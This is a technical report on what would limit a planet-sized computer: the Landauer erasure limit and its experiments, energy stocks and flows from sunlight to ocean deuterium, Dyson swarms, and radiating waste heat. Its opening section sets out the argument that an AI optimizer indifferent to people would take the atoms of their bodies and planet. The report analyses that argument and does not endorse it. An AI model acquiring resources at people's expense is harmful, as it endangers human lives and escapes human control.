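# What would limit a planet-sized computer: energy, matter, heat or errors

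## What could limit a planet-sized computer, and what does it mean for a limit to bind?

A planet-sized computer is a hypothetical machine that processes information using about as much matter as a planet contains, or as much energy as a planet or its star supplies. The idea comes from speculation about what a very advanced civilization or artificial intelligence could eventually build. Its limits can be estimated because the laws of physics constrain such a machine whatever technology it uses. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, gave an early survey of those constraints and used the nickname "Jupiter brain" for a computer the size of a planet or larger.

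The constraint that a machine meets first determines what it would try to acquire. An optimizer (a system that picks its actions to score as highly as possible on some goal) would seek mass if it ran out of matter, sunlight or fuel if it ran out of power, and surface area to radiate heat if it ran out of cooling. One argument about advanced AI is that a machine indifferent to people would still seek the atoms of their bodies and their planet, because it could put those atoms to other uses. This argument assumes that the machine is short of matter rather than power or cooling.

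### Four candidates

Power is the energy that the machine can draw each second. Matter is the raw material for its processors, memory, wiring and radiators. Heat rejection is the removal of waste heat, which in space means radiating it from a surface, since there is no air or water to carry it away. Error correction is a possible limit because parts fail and stray particles flip bits. A large machine has to use some of its hardware and operations to find and repair the resulting errors, which also produces heat and leaves less capacity for useful work.

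Other authors divide the subject differently. Sandberg lists density, speed, communication delays and energy supply, and treats both cooling and error correction under energy. Scharf and Witkowski (2023), in *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones*, use capacity, energy and the physical substrate. This report lists power and heat separately because a power shortage calls for more collectors or fuel, while a cooling shortage calls for more radiators. The two are still linked. Earley (2020) points out in *Engines of Parsimony* that a computer that discards information can keep running only if work flows in and heat flows out at matching rates. Otherwise it warms up until it melts or until errors take up almost all of its capacity.

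The list omits the speed of light because signal delay limits how unified a planet-sized machine can be, not how much its parts compute in total. A signal traveling at light speed takes about 42 milliseconds to cross a distance equal to Earth's diameter.

### Binding constraints and marginal value

A binding constraint is the resource limit that the machine reaches first, so only more of that resource would allow more computation. The marginal value of a resource is the extra computation that one more unit of it would allow.

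For example, a bakery's oven might bake 40 loaves an hour while its supplier delivers enough flour for 100. The oven is the binding limit, so extra flour has a marginal value of zero, while a second oven adds 40 loaves an hour. A third oven adds only 20, because the flour runs out at 100 loaves, and a fourth adds nothing. The bakery now needs more flour to increase its output, although the recipe hasn't changed.

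Chip designers reason the same way with the roofline model. A processor has a top speed for arithmetic and a top speed for fetching data from memory. *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026) explains that if a program does little arithmetic on each byte it fetches, its speed is limited by memory, and faster arithmetic doesn't help.

A rough version for a planet-sized computer is:

useful operations per second = (1 − f) × the smallest of (P/e, H/e, M × r)

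Here P is the power the machine can draw, H is the heat it can reject each second, and e is the energy that one operation turns into heat. M is the mass of the hardware, r is the number of operations per second that a kilogram of hardware performs, and f is the share of capacity that goes to error correction. The smallest of the three terms is the limit that binds, and a little more of either other resource then doesn't make the machine any faster. Error correction reduces the computing rate that power, heat and mass allow by the fraction f, and it becomes the main obstacle when f is close to 1. The formula is a simplification, since e, r and f all depend on temperature and e also depends on speed. Reversible computing, in which the machine could undo every step, is an attempt to bring e close to zero.

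### Why erasing a bit releases heat

For a computer that discards information, e has a lower bound, which the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. His principle concerns logically irreversible operations, whose inputs cannot be worked out from their outputs. The simplest case is resetting a memory cell to 0. An AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, is also irreversible, because an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs.

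*Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) explains why such a cell must release heat when it is reset. Before the reset, the cell is equally likely to hold 0 or 1, so its entropy, a measure of how many states it could be in, is k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. After the reset, only one state is possible and the entropy is zero. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall on average, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least k ln 2. At absolute temperature T, the surroundings must therefore receive at least kT ln 2 of heat, which is the Landauer limit.

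At 300 K, about room temperature, the limit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased. One joule is therefore enough for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses this figure for the resources available to a civilization's computers. The limit falls in proportion to temperature. Sandberg puts it at 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules at 3 K, close to the temperature of the radiation that fills empty space.

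### The experiments

Half a century passed before anyone tested the principle directly. Bérut and colleagues in Lyon reported the first test in 2012 and published a fuller account in 2015. Their memory was a glass bead two micrometres across, suspended in water. A laser beam jumping between two points 10,000 times a second created two traps, one representing 0 and the other 1. To erase the bit, the group dimmed the laser to lower the barrier between the traps, moved the cell holding the water so that the water dragged the bead toward the 0 trap, and then raised the barrier again. They repeated each version of the procedure a few hundred times. Because the heat was so small, they calculated it from the bead's path and the force on it.

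Slower erasure released less heat. Extrapolated to an infinitely slow procedure, the average heat was 0.72 kT, close to the predicted 0.693 kT. But each measurement had an error of about 0.15 kT, and the bead finished in the wrong trap in at least about 5% of runs, so the group averaged only the successful ones.

Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, removed most of that doubt. A camera located a fluorescent particle every 10 milliseconds, and a computer applied voltages that pushed it as though it sat in a landscape with two valleys. The barrier between the valleys was high enough to make erasure complete, and the extrapolated work was 0.71 kT, with an uncertainty of 0.03. In a control, the team raised and lowered the barrier in the same way but left out the tilt that forces the particle into one valley, so that no information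 was lost. The work dropped to 0.05 kT. Moving the particle slowly therefore takes almost no work, and the heat comes from the loss of information. An electrical experiment reviewed in *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) also showed that moving charge through a resistor without erasing anything can release much less heat than kT ln 2.

Later groups have repeated the test with electrical circuits, nanomagnets and quantum systems. Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, used a tiny vibrating lever and came within 1% of the limit when they erased slowly. They found that slow erasures take kT × (ln 2 + B/τ) of work, where τ is the duration and B is about 4.2 periods of the lever's vibration. Erasing in six periods, or about 6 milliseconds, therefore takes roughly twice the Landauer limit. A machine that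 erases faster needs more energy for each bit, and it can approach the Landauer limit only by erasing slowly.

Dago and Bellon (2026), in *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath*, erased a bit using 22% less energy than the Landauer limit by delaying when the electronics switched the lever from one valley to the other. The delay works because the apparatus records which valley the lever came from, and that record must eventually be erased too. Dago and Bellon conclude that the limit stands.

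The other challenge concerns what the experiments measured. *Information-thermodynamics link revisited* (2019) objects that several of them count only the energy the particle gives off and leave out the work of controlling the traps, which takes at least several kT. Jun and colleagues did exclude the camera, the computer and the lighting, on the grounds that these don't affect the work done on the particle. The objection is a good reason not to read 0.71 kT as the total energy needed to run a memory. But it doesn't relax the limit for a planet-sized computer, because the omitted energy is needed in addition to the minimum the limit sets.

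### How far today's chips are from the limit

Estimates of how much energy computers use relative to the Landauer limit vary by a factor of 100,000, mostly because they count different things. The Scientific American article *‘Momentum Computing’ Pushes Technology’s Thermodynamic Limits* gives a few thousand times the limit for one logical operation in silicon. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a thousand to a million times the limit for one switch of a logic gate. Earley gives around 100 million times the limit for conventional computers.

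*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) collects energy figures that account for much of the spread. Switching a gate in CMOS, the standard silicon technology, takes between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹³ joules, or 35,000 to 35 million times the Landauer limit at 300 K. Sending one bit across a chip takes about 200 million times the limit, and sending it off the chip can take more than three billion times the limit. So a computer may use far more energy to move data than to perform logic. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts the hardware of 2026 at about 10¹² floating-point operations (calculations on numbers with a fractional part) per joule. Each operation therefore takes about 350 million times the Landauer limit, though the comparison is loose because one operation involves many erasures.

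Part of the gap is needed for reliability. A transistor that stored its bit with an energy of only kT ln 2 would flip at random because of its own heat. Ho and colleagues estimate that reliable storage needs ten to a hundred times more energy, and conventional circuits dissipate most of that energy each time they switch. They calculate that the best possible conventional chip would do 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times better than the chips of 2023. Even this chip would use some 70,000 times the Landauer limit for each operation. Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) gives conventional chips less room to improve, only a factor of ten at the level of the individual device. A ceiling calculated from the Landauer limit therefore applies to hardware that nobody has built.

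### How much heat a surface can radiate

The Stefan–Boltzmann law also matters throughout. A perfectly black surface at absolute temperature T radiates σT⁴ watts from each square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴. Real surfaces radiate somewhat less, and the machine must also get rid of any heat it absorbs from its surroundings.

Radiated power grows with the fourth power of temperature, so temperature matters a great deal. A square metre radiates 459 watts at 300 K, 7,300 watts at 600 K, and about five millionths of a watt at 3 K. Sandberg notes that volume grows with the cube of the radius and surface only with the square, so a larger ball of hardware runs hotter if each cubic metre gives off the same heat.

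Together, the two laws mean that the best temperature depends on whether power or radiating surface is scarce. If power is scarce, a cold machine is better because erasing a bit takes less energy. A hot machine uses more energy per erasure, but its surface sheds so much more heat that it can keep up with more erasures per second, which makes it better when radiating surface is scarce.

### Operations per second and operations ever

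People who compare very large computers often confuse a machine's rate, in operations per second, with its total, the number of operations it will ever complete. A flow, such as sunlight in watts, limits the rate, and a stock, such as fuel in joules, limits the total.

Scharf and Witkowski write the limit on the rate as εP/(α kT ln 2). P is again the power, ε is the fraction of it that can do useful work, and α is the energy each operation uses, as a multiple of the Landauer limit. Replacing the power P with a stock of energy E turns this into a limit on the total number of operations. A battery that holds a million joules can power at most 3.5 × 10²⁶ erasures at 300 K. Draining it over a century instead of in one second cuts the rate by a factor of three billion but doesn't change the maximum number of erasures.

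The four candidates affect the rate of computation and the total amount differently. Heat rejection limits only the rate, because a machine with a small radiator can finish any calculation if it runs slowly enough for long enough. Matter used as hardware limits the rate and the size of the memory, but running a processor does not use up its atoms. Matter used as fuel is consumed, so it limits the total. Error correction limits both the rate and the total, because stored data decay even while the machine is idle, and correcting them uses some energy.

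The right measure depends on the machine's goal. A machine with a deadline or a rival needs to compute at a high rate. If the goal is only to compute as much as possible before the energy runs out, the machine can run slowly, and it may use the same planet quite differently.

### The inputs

The calculations in the rest of the text use these values.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sun's total output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ W | standard value; Sandberg rounds it to 4 × 10²⁶ W |
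| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W | 1,361 W/m² × the area of Earth's disc, 1.28 × 10¹⁴ m² |
| Earth's mass | 6.0 × 10²⁴ kg | standard value |
| Earth's surface | 5.1 × 10¹⁴ m² | sphere with a radius of 6,371 km |
| Mass of all human bodies | about 4 × 10¹¹ kg | 8.2 billion people × 50 kg, children included |
| Human energy use | about 2 × 10¹³ W | roughly 6 × 10²⁰ J a year ÷ 3.16 × 10⁷ s |
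| Landauer limit at 300 K | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J per bit | kT ln 2 |
| Radiation from a black surface at 300 K | 459 W/m² | σT⁴ |

The figure for sunlight applies at the top of the atmosphere. Clouds and air reflect or absorb some of that light, and Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021) gives about 10¹⁷ watts at the ground. The values for human bodies and human energy use are round estimates, accurate to within perhaps 20%.

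## How much power could it draw?

A planet-sized computer could run on a flow of energy, such as sunlight, or on a stock of fuel, which it could burn in a day or over a billion years. The calculations below compare the two by finding how long sunlight would take to deliver as much energy to Earth as each stock contains.

### Sunlight on Earth

Sunlight is by far the largest flow of energy on the planet. Earth receives 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W of it, based on the standard solar values in the International Astronomical Union's *Resolution B3 on recommended nominal conversion constants* (2015). Humanity uses less than one eight-thousandth as much power. At the Landauer limit for 300 K, the sunlight would be enough to erase 6 × 10³⁷ bits per second.

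No machine could turn all the sunlight Earth intercepts into usable power. About 10¹⁷ W reaches the surface, and a typical solar cell converts 20% of the light it receives, the value used in *Potential technosignature from anomalously low deuterium/hydrogen (D/H) in planetary water* (Catling, Krissansen-Totton and Robinson, 2024). Such cells would supply about 2 × 10¹⁶ W if they covered all land and sea. Better converters above the atmosphere could supply at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ W, because thermodynamics limits a converter at 300 K to turning 95% of sunlight into work (1 − 300/5,772, where 5,772 K is the temperature of the Sun's surface).

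Wind, rivers and plants get their energy from the same sunlight, so they don't add to the total. Catling and colleagues note that wind, tides and geothermal heat together could not sustain even 10¹⁵ W.

### Earth's internal heat

Heat leaks out of Earth's interior at about 47 terawatts (TW, trillions of watts), more than twice the power humanity uses. *Geo-neutrinos and the Radioactive Power of the Earth* (2011) gives 47 ± 2 TW, and *Deep-Ocean Application-Specific Neutrino Experiment* (2026) gives 46 ± 3 TW. Averaged over the planet's surface, this heat comes to 0.09 watts per square metre, or 0.03% of the 340 watts per square metre that arrive as sunlight.

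Some of this heat comes from the decay of radioactive elements, and the rest is left over from Earth's formation. The 2011 study puts the leftover part at 12 to 30 TW. Earth's 6 × 10²⁴ kg of rock and metal is on average perhaps 2,500 K hotter than its surface, and each kilogram releases roughly 1,000 joules as it cools by one kelvin. The planet therefore stores about 1.5 × 10³¹ joules of heat, equal to nearly three million years of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

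A machine would have trouble using this heat quickly because rock conducts it badly. Drawing much more than 47 TW for long would mean pumping fluid through the deep interior or bringing hot rock to the surface. Only a fraction of the heat could become useful work, and that fraction would shrink as the planet cooled.

### Uranium and thorium

Fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, releases about 8 × 10¹³ joules per kilogram of uranium or thorium if every atom splits. The amount of fuel available depends on how much rock the machine can process.

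Nachtrieb and Smith's *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) lists 10.7 million tonnes of uranium resources, which would yield 5.6 × 10²¹ joules in today's reactors. Sunlight delivers that much energy to Earth in nine hours. Today's reactors release less than 1% of the energy in natural uranium because they mostly split one rare isotope. Breeder reactors, which convert the common isotope into usable fuel, could get as much energy from the same uranium as Earth receives from sunlight in about two months. The coal, oil and gas in the paper's inventory hold about six weeks' worth of sunlight.

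The mantle, the thick layer of rock between Earth's crust and core, holds far more uranium and thorium, but in traces. One of the models in *Geoneutrinos (and reactor neutrinos) do not visibly decay* (2026) has 13 billionths of a gram of uranium and 47 billionths of a gram of thorium in each gram of mantle rock. The mantle's mass is about 4 × 10²⁴ kg, so the calculation is:

60 × 10⁻⁹ × 4 × 10²⁴ kg × 8 × 10¹³ J/kg = 1.9 × 10³¹ J

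This equals about 3.5 million years of sunlight. Nobody has sampled the deep mantle directly, and the full range of abundances the study allows gives 5 × 10³⁰ to 7 × 10³¹ joules.

The fuel is also very dilute. A kilogram of mantle rock contains about 5 million joules of fission energy, roughly the energy needed to lift it 500 kilometres. The mantle extends down to 2,900 kilometres, so raising much of the rock would take more energy than its fuel yields, unless the machine recovered energy by lowering the spent rock again.

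### Deuterium in the oceans

Seawater is a much richer fuel. A small share of its hydrogen is deuterium, whose nucleus contains a neutron as well as a proton. Deuterium releases energy through fusion, in which light nuclei join to form heavier ones. Catling and colleagues calculate how much deuterium seawater holds as follows.

1. A kilogram of water contains 111 moles of hydrogen atoms, and about 156 in every million of them are deuterium. That makes 0.0173 moles, or 0.035 grams.
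2. The oceans have a mass of 1.43 × 10²¹ kg, so they hold 5.0 × 10¹⁶ kg of deuterium.
3. Two deuterium nuclei fuse into either tritium (hydrogen with two neutrons) or helium-3, and that product then fuses with a third deuterium nucleus. Overall, three deuterium nuclei become one helium-4 nucleus, a proton and a neutron.
4. The products weigh 0.4% less than the fuel. By E = mc², the missing mass appears as 3.5 × 10¹⁴ joules for each kilogram of deuterium.

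Multiplying the mass by the energy per kilogram gives the total:

5.0 × 10¹⁶ kg × 3.5 × 10¹⁴ J/kg = 1.7 × 10³¹ J

The oceans' deuterium holds enough energy to match the sunlight that reaches Earth, 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W, for 10¹⁴ seconds, or about three million years.

Nachtrieb and Smith get 1.6 × 10³¹ joules, starting from a slightly smaller ocean and a slightly lower concentration, the 33 grams per cubic metre of seawater given by the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency. *Up-down asymmetric tokamaks* (2016) gives a round 10³⁰ joules. This figure may be lower because it assumes a less complete burn. A reactor that fused pairs of deuterium nuclei but left the tritium and helium-3 unused would release only a quarter of the energy, about 4 × 10³⁰ joules.

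All these totals assume a reactor that runs on deuterium alone, which is hard to build. Fusion research concentrates on a mixture of deuterium and tritium because it ignites at about 50 million kelvin, while pure deuterium needs about 400 million. *Introduction to Fusion Ignition Principles* (2024) describes the conditions for pure deuterium as about 100 times more demanding. But tritium decays with a half-life of 12 years, so a power plant has to make it from lithium-6, an uncommon form of lithium. Based on the figures in Catling and colleagues' paper, the lithium-6 in seawater would support about 5 × 10²⁷ joules of deuterium–tritium fusion, equal to only about 900 years of sunlight.

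Real power plants would also lose some of the energy as heat. Catling and colleagues assume that a third of it becomes useful, which would reduce three million years of raw sunlight to one million years of usable power. Solar panels have losses too, so the comparison between the two sources would change by less than a factor of three.

### Ordinary hydrogen

The oceans contain about 1.6 × 10²⁰ kg of ordinary hydrogen, over three thousand times the mass of their deuterium. Fusing all of it into helium would turn 0.7% of its mass into about 10³⁵ joules of energy, as much as Earth receives from sunlight in 19 billion years.

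Catling and colleagues leave this energy out of their inventory, because two ordinary hydrogen nuclei are more than 20 orders of magnitude less likely to fuse in a collision than the nuclei in a deuterium reactor. The Sun can run on ordinary hydrogen only because it is so large. Averaged over its mass of 2 × 10³⁰ kg, its output is 0.0002 watts per kilogram. A machine would need a way to speed up the reaction, and nobody has found one, so 10³⁵ joules is an upper bound that no known reactor could approach.

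### When a power shortage is a shortage of water

If the machine runs on fusion, acquiring more water for fuel would give it more energy. The formula for the machine's speed treats power and matter separately, so extra matter appears worthless when power is the limit. That holds if the power comes from sunlight and the machine already has all the collectors it can use.

A kilogram of seawater yields about 1.2 × 10¹⁰ joules from its deuterium, and *Introduction to Fusion Ignition Principles* compares the energy in a litre of it to that in 300 litres of gasoline. To match the power of all the sunlight reaching Earth, a machine would have to process 14,000 tonnes of seawater per second, a little less than the flow of the Mississippi. It would consume only about half a tonne of deuterium each second and could return the rest of the water to the ocean.

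Jupiter probably holds about a million times as much deuterium as Earth's oceans. Its mass is 1.9 × 10²⁷ kg, about three-quarters of it hydrogen, and Catling and colleagues expect giant planets to have roughly the same proportion of deuterium as the gas they formed from, around 20 atoms per million hydrogen atoms. The oceans are closer and have about eight times the concentration, which matters most to a machine in its early stages.

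### The Sun's whole output

Earth receives very little of the Sun's light. The share is the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere around the Sun at Earth's distance:

πR² / 4πd² = (6.37 × 10⁶ m)² / (4 × (1.496 × 10¹¹ m)²) = 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth intercepts one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. A machine that captured all of that output would have 3.8 × 10²⁶ W, enough to erase 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second at 300 K. The deuterium in Earth's oceans could supply the same power for about half a day.

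The usual proposal for capturing this light is a Dyson swarm, a very large number of satellites around a star that together collect much or all of its output. The physicist Freeman Dyson published the idea in 1960. According to a review by Wright (2020), Dyson meant a loose collection of objects on independent orbits and rejected a solid shell as "mechanically impossible", though popular accounts often picture one.

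One problem with a rigid shell is that nothing keeps it centred. The star's pull on the near side of a uniform shell exactly cancels its pull on the far side, wherever the star sits inside, and Wright shows that the pressure of the starlight cancels in the same way. A small push from a passing planet would therefore set the shell drifting until it hit the star, unless thrusters corrected its course. Wright roughly estimates that if a planet as heavy as Jupiter came as close to a shell of the same mass as Earth is to the Sun, the shell would use itself up as propellant in about 200 years, even with the Sun's whole output powering its thrusters. The figure depends heavily on the planets nearby, so thrusters could hold the shell in place for much longer if the builders had used up the planets for material.

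The shell would also buckle. Its parts don't orbit, so only the stiffness of the material can hold them up against the star's gravity. By Wright's calculation, a shell ten metres thick with the density of water would have to be about a billion times stiffer than any known material. Thickening it wouldn't help, because a shell 100 kilometres thick, with a tenth of that density, would outweigh the Sun and collapse under its own gravity.

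McInnes (2025), in *Ringworlds and Dyson spheres can be stable*, finds an exception to the first problem. When two bodies orbit each other, a shell around the smaller one can stay in place under certain conditions. His analysis leaves out the strength of the material, and the exception doesn't apply to a shell around the Sun, because the Sun is far larger than anything orbiting it.

The satellites in a swarm avoid both problems because each one stays up by following its own orbit, but they could still collide. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) finds conditions under which orbiting reflectors stay stable without active control, and suggests stacking their orbits in parallel planes to reduce collisions.

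A swarm also needs matter, for collectors instead of fuel. A sphere at Earth's distance from the Sun has an area of 2.8 × 10²³ m². If each square metre of collector weighed a kilogram, the swarm would have about 5% of Earth's mass. It could be much lighter closer to the Sun, where the same light passes through a smaller area.

Over time, a solar collector supplies far more energy than fusion could extract from the same mass of seawater. A one-kilogram collector at Earth's distance from the Sun intercepts 1,361 W, so in about 100 days it receives as much energy as fusing the seawater could yield, and it keeps working after that. For a long-lived machine, fusion fuel is therefore mainly useful for starting up or for operating far from the Sun.

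How soon anyone could build a swarm is a separate question. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) notes that people rarely work out how hard such projects would be, even for very capable AI. The closest work it cites is Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system, which could double in size within weeks if robot labour were abundant. That design concerns the early growth of energy production, and a full swarm would take many more doublings.

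| Source | Flow or stock | Amount | Compared with sunlight reaching Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching Earth | flow | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W | 1 |
| Earth's internal heat, as it escapes | flow | 4.7 × 10¹³ W | 0.03% |
| Known uranium, today's reactors | stock | 5.6 × 10²¹ J | 9 hours |
| Uranium and thorium in the mantle | stock | about 2 × 10³¹ J | about 3.5 million years |
| Ocean deuterium, burned with tritium | stock | about 5 × 10²⁷ J | about 900 years |
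| Ocean deuterium, burned alone | stock | 1.7 × 10³¹ J | about 3 million years |
| Ordinary hydrogen in the oceans | stock | about 10³⁵ J | about 19 billion years |
| The Sun's whole output | flow | 3.8 × 10²⁶ W | 2.2 billion times |

### Today's data centres on the same scale

The world's data centres used roughly 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. That is about 0.3% of all human energy use and one part in three million of the sunlight reaching Earth.

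Rapid growth would close that gap sooner than its size suggests. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that energy use growing at 15% a year, the recent rate they give for AI's electricity demand, would take about 60 years to match all the sunlight reaching Earth and about 200 to match the Sun's whole output. But they apply that rate to all human energy use, of which data centres are a tiny part. Starting from data centres alone, growth at that rate would take about a century to match the sunlight reaching Earth. Their figure for AI, 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, also seems to cover all data centres, since they label the chart of the same data as data-centre capacity. The calculation assumes steady growth and isn't evidence for it.

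Construction of a new data centre can now be held up by a shortage of grid connections, processors or memory chips. Figures for electricity use don't show which is scarcest, because they record what data centres consumed, not what they lacked. Idle equipment would be better evidence. If finished processors are in storage because no site can power them, electricity is what limits construction, whereas empty buildings that already have power indicate a shortage of processors or memory. The limit can differ between sites and change within a year.

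Nachtrieb and Smith cite strained power grids as one reason companies are planning data centres in orbit, and note that SpaceX has applied for permission to launch a constellation of them. These plans suggest that some companies expect electricity on the ground to be hard to get, but they don't establish that it is scarcer than chips.

Today's shortages of power and chips come from a lack of things that people build, such as transformers, turbines and chip factories. A company that can't get a grid connection is short of equipment, even though Earth receives three million times the power that the company's whole industry uses. A shortage of memory chips reflects a lack of factories and is little evidence about whether Earth has enough silicon. A planet-sized computer could run into quite different limits, because its power supply and factories would already have been built.

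## How fast could it get rid of its heat?

A planet-sized computer would turn nearly all the power it used into heat, which it would have to radiate into space. How much heat it could shed would depend on whether it was a bare ball, a ball with radiators spread around it, or a world with oceans and an atmosphere.

### A bare planet

If Earth had no air or water and its whole surface, 5.1 × 10¹⁴ m², radiated perfectly, it could shed heat at a rate equal to that area times σT⁴.

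| Surface temperature | Heat radiated per square metre | Heat radiated by the whole planet | Compared with sunlight reaching Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 255 K | 240 W | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ W | 0.7 |
| 300 K | 459 W | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ W | 1.3 |
| 373 K | 1,100 W | 5.6 × 10¹⁷ W | 3.2 |
| 1,000 K | 56,700 W | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ W | 166 |

An Earth-sized black ball at 255 K would radiate as much as Earth does today. Water boils at 373 K at sea level, and Sandberg thinks molecular machinery could withstand at most roughly 1,000 K.

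These totals include absorbed sunlight as well as the machine's own heat. A completely black Earth would absorb 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W of sunlight and settle at 278 K with no machine on it. At 300 K it could radiate only about 6 × 10¹⁶ W of heat from other sources, such as fusion reactors, unless the machine shaded the planet. A machine that ran on the absorbed sunlight would add no heat, because that light turns into heat anyway.

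A computer that shed 2.3 × 10¹⁷ W could perform 8 × 10³⁷ erasures per second at the Landauer limit for 300 K. The sunlight reaching Earth could power 6 × 10³⁷ erasures per second, so power and cooling set similar limits for a sunlit planet at room temperature. If the machine burned fuel, cooling would be the tighter limit, because the deuterium in the oceans could release energy far faster than the surface could radiate it.

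### A solid ball of hardware

A machine that filled the planet's interior would also have to get its heat to the surface. Sandberg worked out how large a ball of hardware can be if it cools only by radiating from its own surface:

1. A ball of radius R has a volume of 4πR³/3. If each cubic metre gives off P watts, the ball gives off 4πR³P/3 watts.
2. Its surface has an area of 4πR² and radiates 4πR²σT⁴ watts.
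3. These are equal when R = 3σT⁴/P. A larger ball would become hotter than T.

In a later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, he applied the formula at 3,600 K, the temperature above which he expects any molecular material to melt. At the power density of a computer chip, 100 watts per cubic centimetre, a ball of hardware could have a radius of at most 29 centimetres. At that of a human brain, about 0.0143 watts per cubic centimetre, the radius could reach 2 kilometres.

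Nobody knows how to compute at 3,600 K, and a cooler computer would have to be much smaller. A ball with brain-like power density could have a radius of up to 12 metres at 1,000 K, but only 10 centimetres at 300 K, slightly larger than a real brain. The maximum radius grows with the fourth power of temperature and the volume with the twelfth, so doubling the temperature allows about 4,000 times as much hardware at the same power density.

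By the same formula, an Earth-sized ball at 300 K could sustain a power density of 0.0002 watts per cubic metre, or one watt for every 25,000 tonnes. A brain gives off about 66 million times as much heat per cubic metre. Sandberg therefore expected a planet-sized system to consist mostly of passive storage or to use reversible computing, which gives off less heat if it runs slowly.

Even these sizes are possible only if heat moves easily through the interior, and ordinary conduction is far too slow. The centre of an evenly heated ball is hotter than its surface by PR²/6κ, where P is the power produced per unit volume, R is the radius and κ is the material's thermal conductivity. Diamond conducts heat better than almost any other solid, at about 2,000 watts per metre per kelvin. Yet the centre of a diamond ball with a 2-kilometre radius and brain-like power density would be nearly five million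 kelvin hotter than the surface, so a large machine needs a moving coolant.

### Pumping heat to the surface

Coolant channels take up room that hardware could otherwise use. Sandberg's post models this by imagining a ball that grows one thin shell at a time. The pipes in each new shell have to carry all the heat from the hardware beneath it, so only the rest of the shell can hold more hardware:

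V′(R) = 4πR² − PV/X

In a small ball, the pipes that carry heat out take up little room, so the volume of computing hardware, V, grows almost as fast as the ball. In a large ball, the pipes take up nearly all of each new shell, and V approaches 4πR² × X/P, where R is the ball's radius, X is the heat that one square metre of pipe cross-section can carry per second, and P is the heat that one cubic metre of hardware produces per second. V then grows only as R², although the ball's total volume grows as R³.

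This is the volume of a surface layer X/P thick, so a large ball holds no more working hardware than that layer could. Sandberg's example uses quantum-dot logic, a proposed type of circuit that would give off about 62,000 watts per cubic metre, and pipes that carry 100,000 watts per square metre. The layer would be 1.6 metres thick. In a ball with a radius of one kilometre, the formula gives about 20 million cubic metres of hardware, or 0.5% of the ball's volume. (The post gives 7.7 million, which doesn't follow from its equation.) In a ball the size of Earth, the share would be less than a millionth.

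Sandberg's value for X is probably too low. It comes from the rate at which heat passes through a pipe wall into a coolant, and a stream can carry much more heat along its length. Water that flows at one metre per second and warms by 10 K carries 42 million watts per square metre, if we ignore the power needed to pump it. With that value the layer would be nearly 700 metres thick. But the surface would then have to radiate 42 million watts per square metre, 90,000 times what it can radiate at 300 K, so the limit would be the radiating surface rather than the pipes.

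Cooling is harder for a very cold machine, because most materials hold very little heat near absolute zero. One possible coolant is superfluid helium, which flows without friction. Sandberg estimates that at 1.8 to 1.9 K it could carry about 1.2 watts per square centimetre along a one-metre pipe.

### The Zeus design

In a 1999 paper, Sandberg sketched a cold planet-sized computer called Zeus. Zeus is a nearly solid sphere of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times Earth's mass. A shield around the sphere blocks radiation and holds the radiators, and fusion reactors outside the shield supply the power.

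The processors and memory form a layer only 1,350 metres thick at the surface, because optical links between distant parts of the layer fill almost all of the interior. Sandberg assumed that only 1% of links would be long-range, but these still take up about 2,200 times the volume of the processors and memory. Their position near the surface also makes the processors and memory easier to cool.

Zeus runs at 4 K, just above the 3 K of the radiation that fills space. Its surface can shed only about 10¹⁰ watts at that temperature, less than a fifth of what the world's data centres drew in 2025. This is enough to erase 2.6 × 10³² bits per second. Most of Zeus's circuits are reversible, so it erases few bits per operation and can do more computing than that power would otherwise allow. The same sphere at 300 K could shed about 47 million times as much heat.

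### Radiators in space

A sphere has less surface for its volume than any other shape, and Sandberg calls it the worst choice for a radiator. He suggests surrounding a planet-sized computer with a ring of large radiator sails in orbit, connected to the ground by pipes. Thin sails have a lot of surface for their mass, so a modest amount of extra matter could greatly increase the heat the machine sheds.

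The panels have to be spread out, though, because crowded panels absorb each other's heat. A cluster can radiate no more than a black surface wrapped around it at the same temperature, however many panels it contains. A sphere at the distance of geosynchronous orbit, where satellites keep pace with Earth's rotation, has 44 times Earth's surface area. At 300 K it could radiate 10¹⁹ watts. A sphere at Earth's distance from the Sun could radiate 1.3 × 10²⁶ watts at the same temperature, a third of the Sun's output. A Dyson swarm that used all the sunlight would have to run at about 394 K at that distance. To stay at 300 K, it would have to be 1.7 times as far from the Sun.

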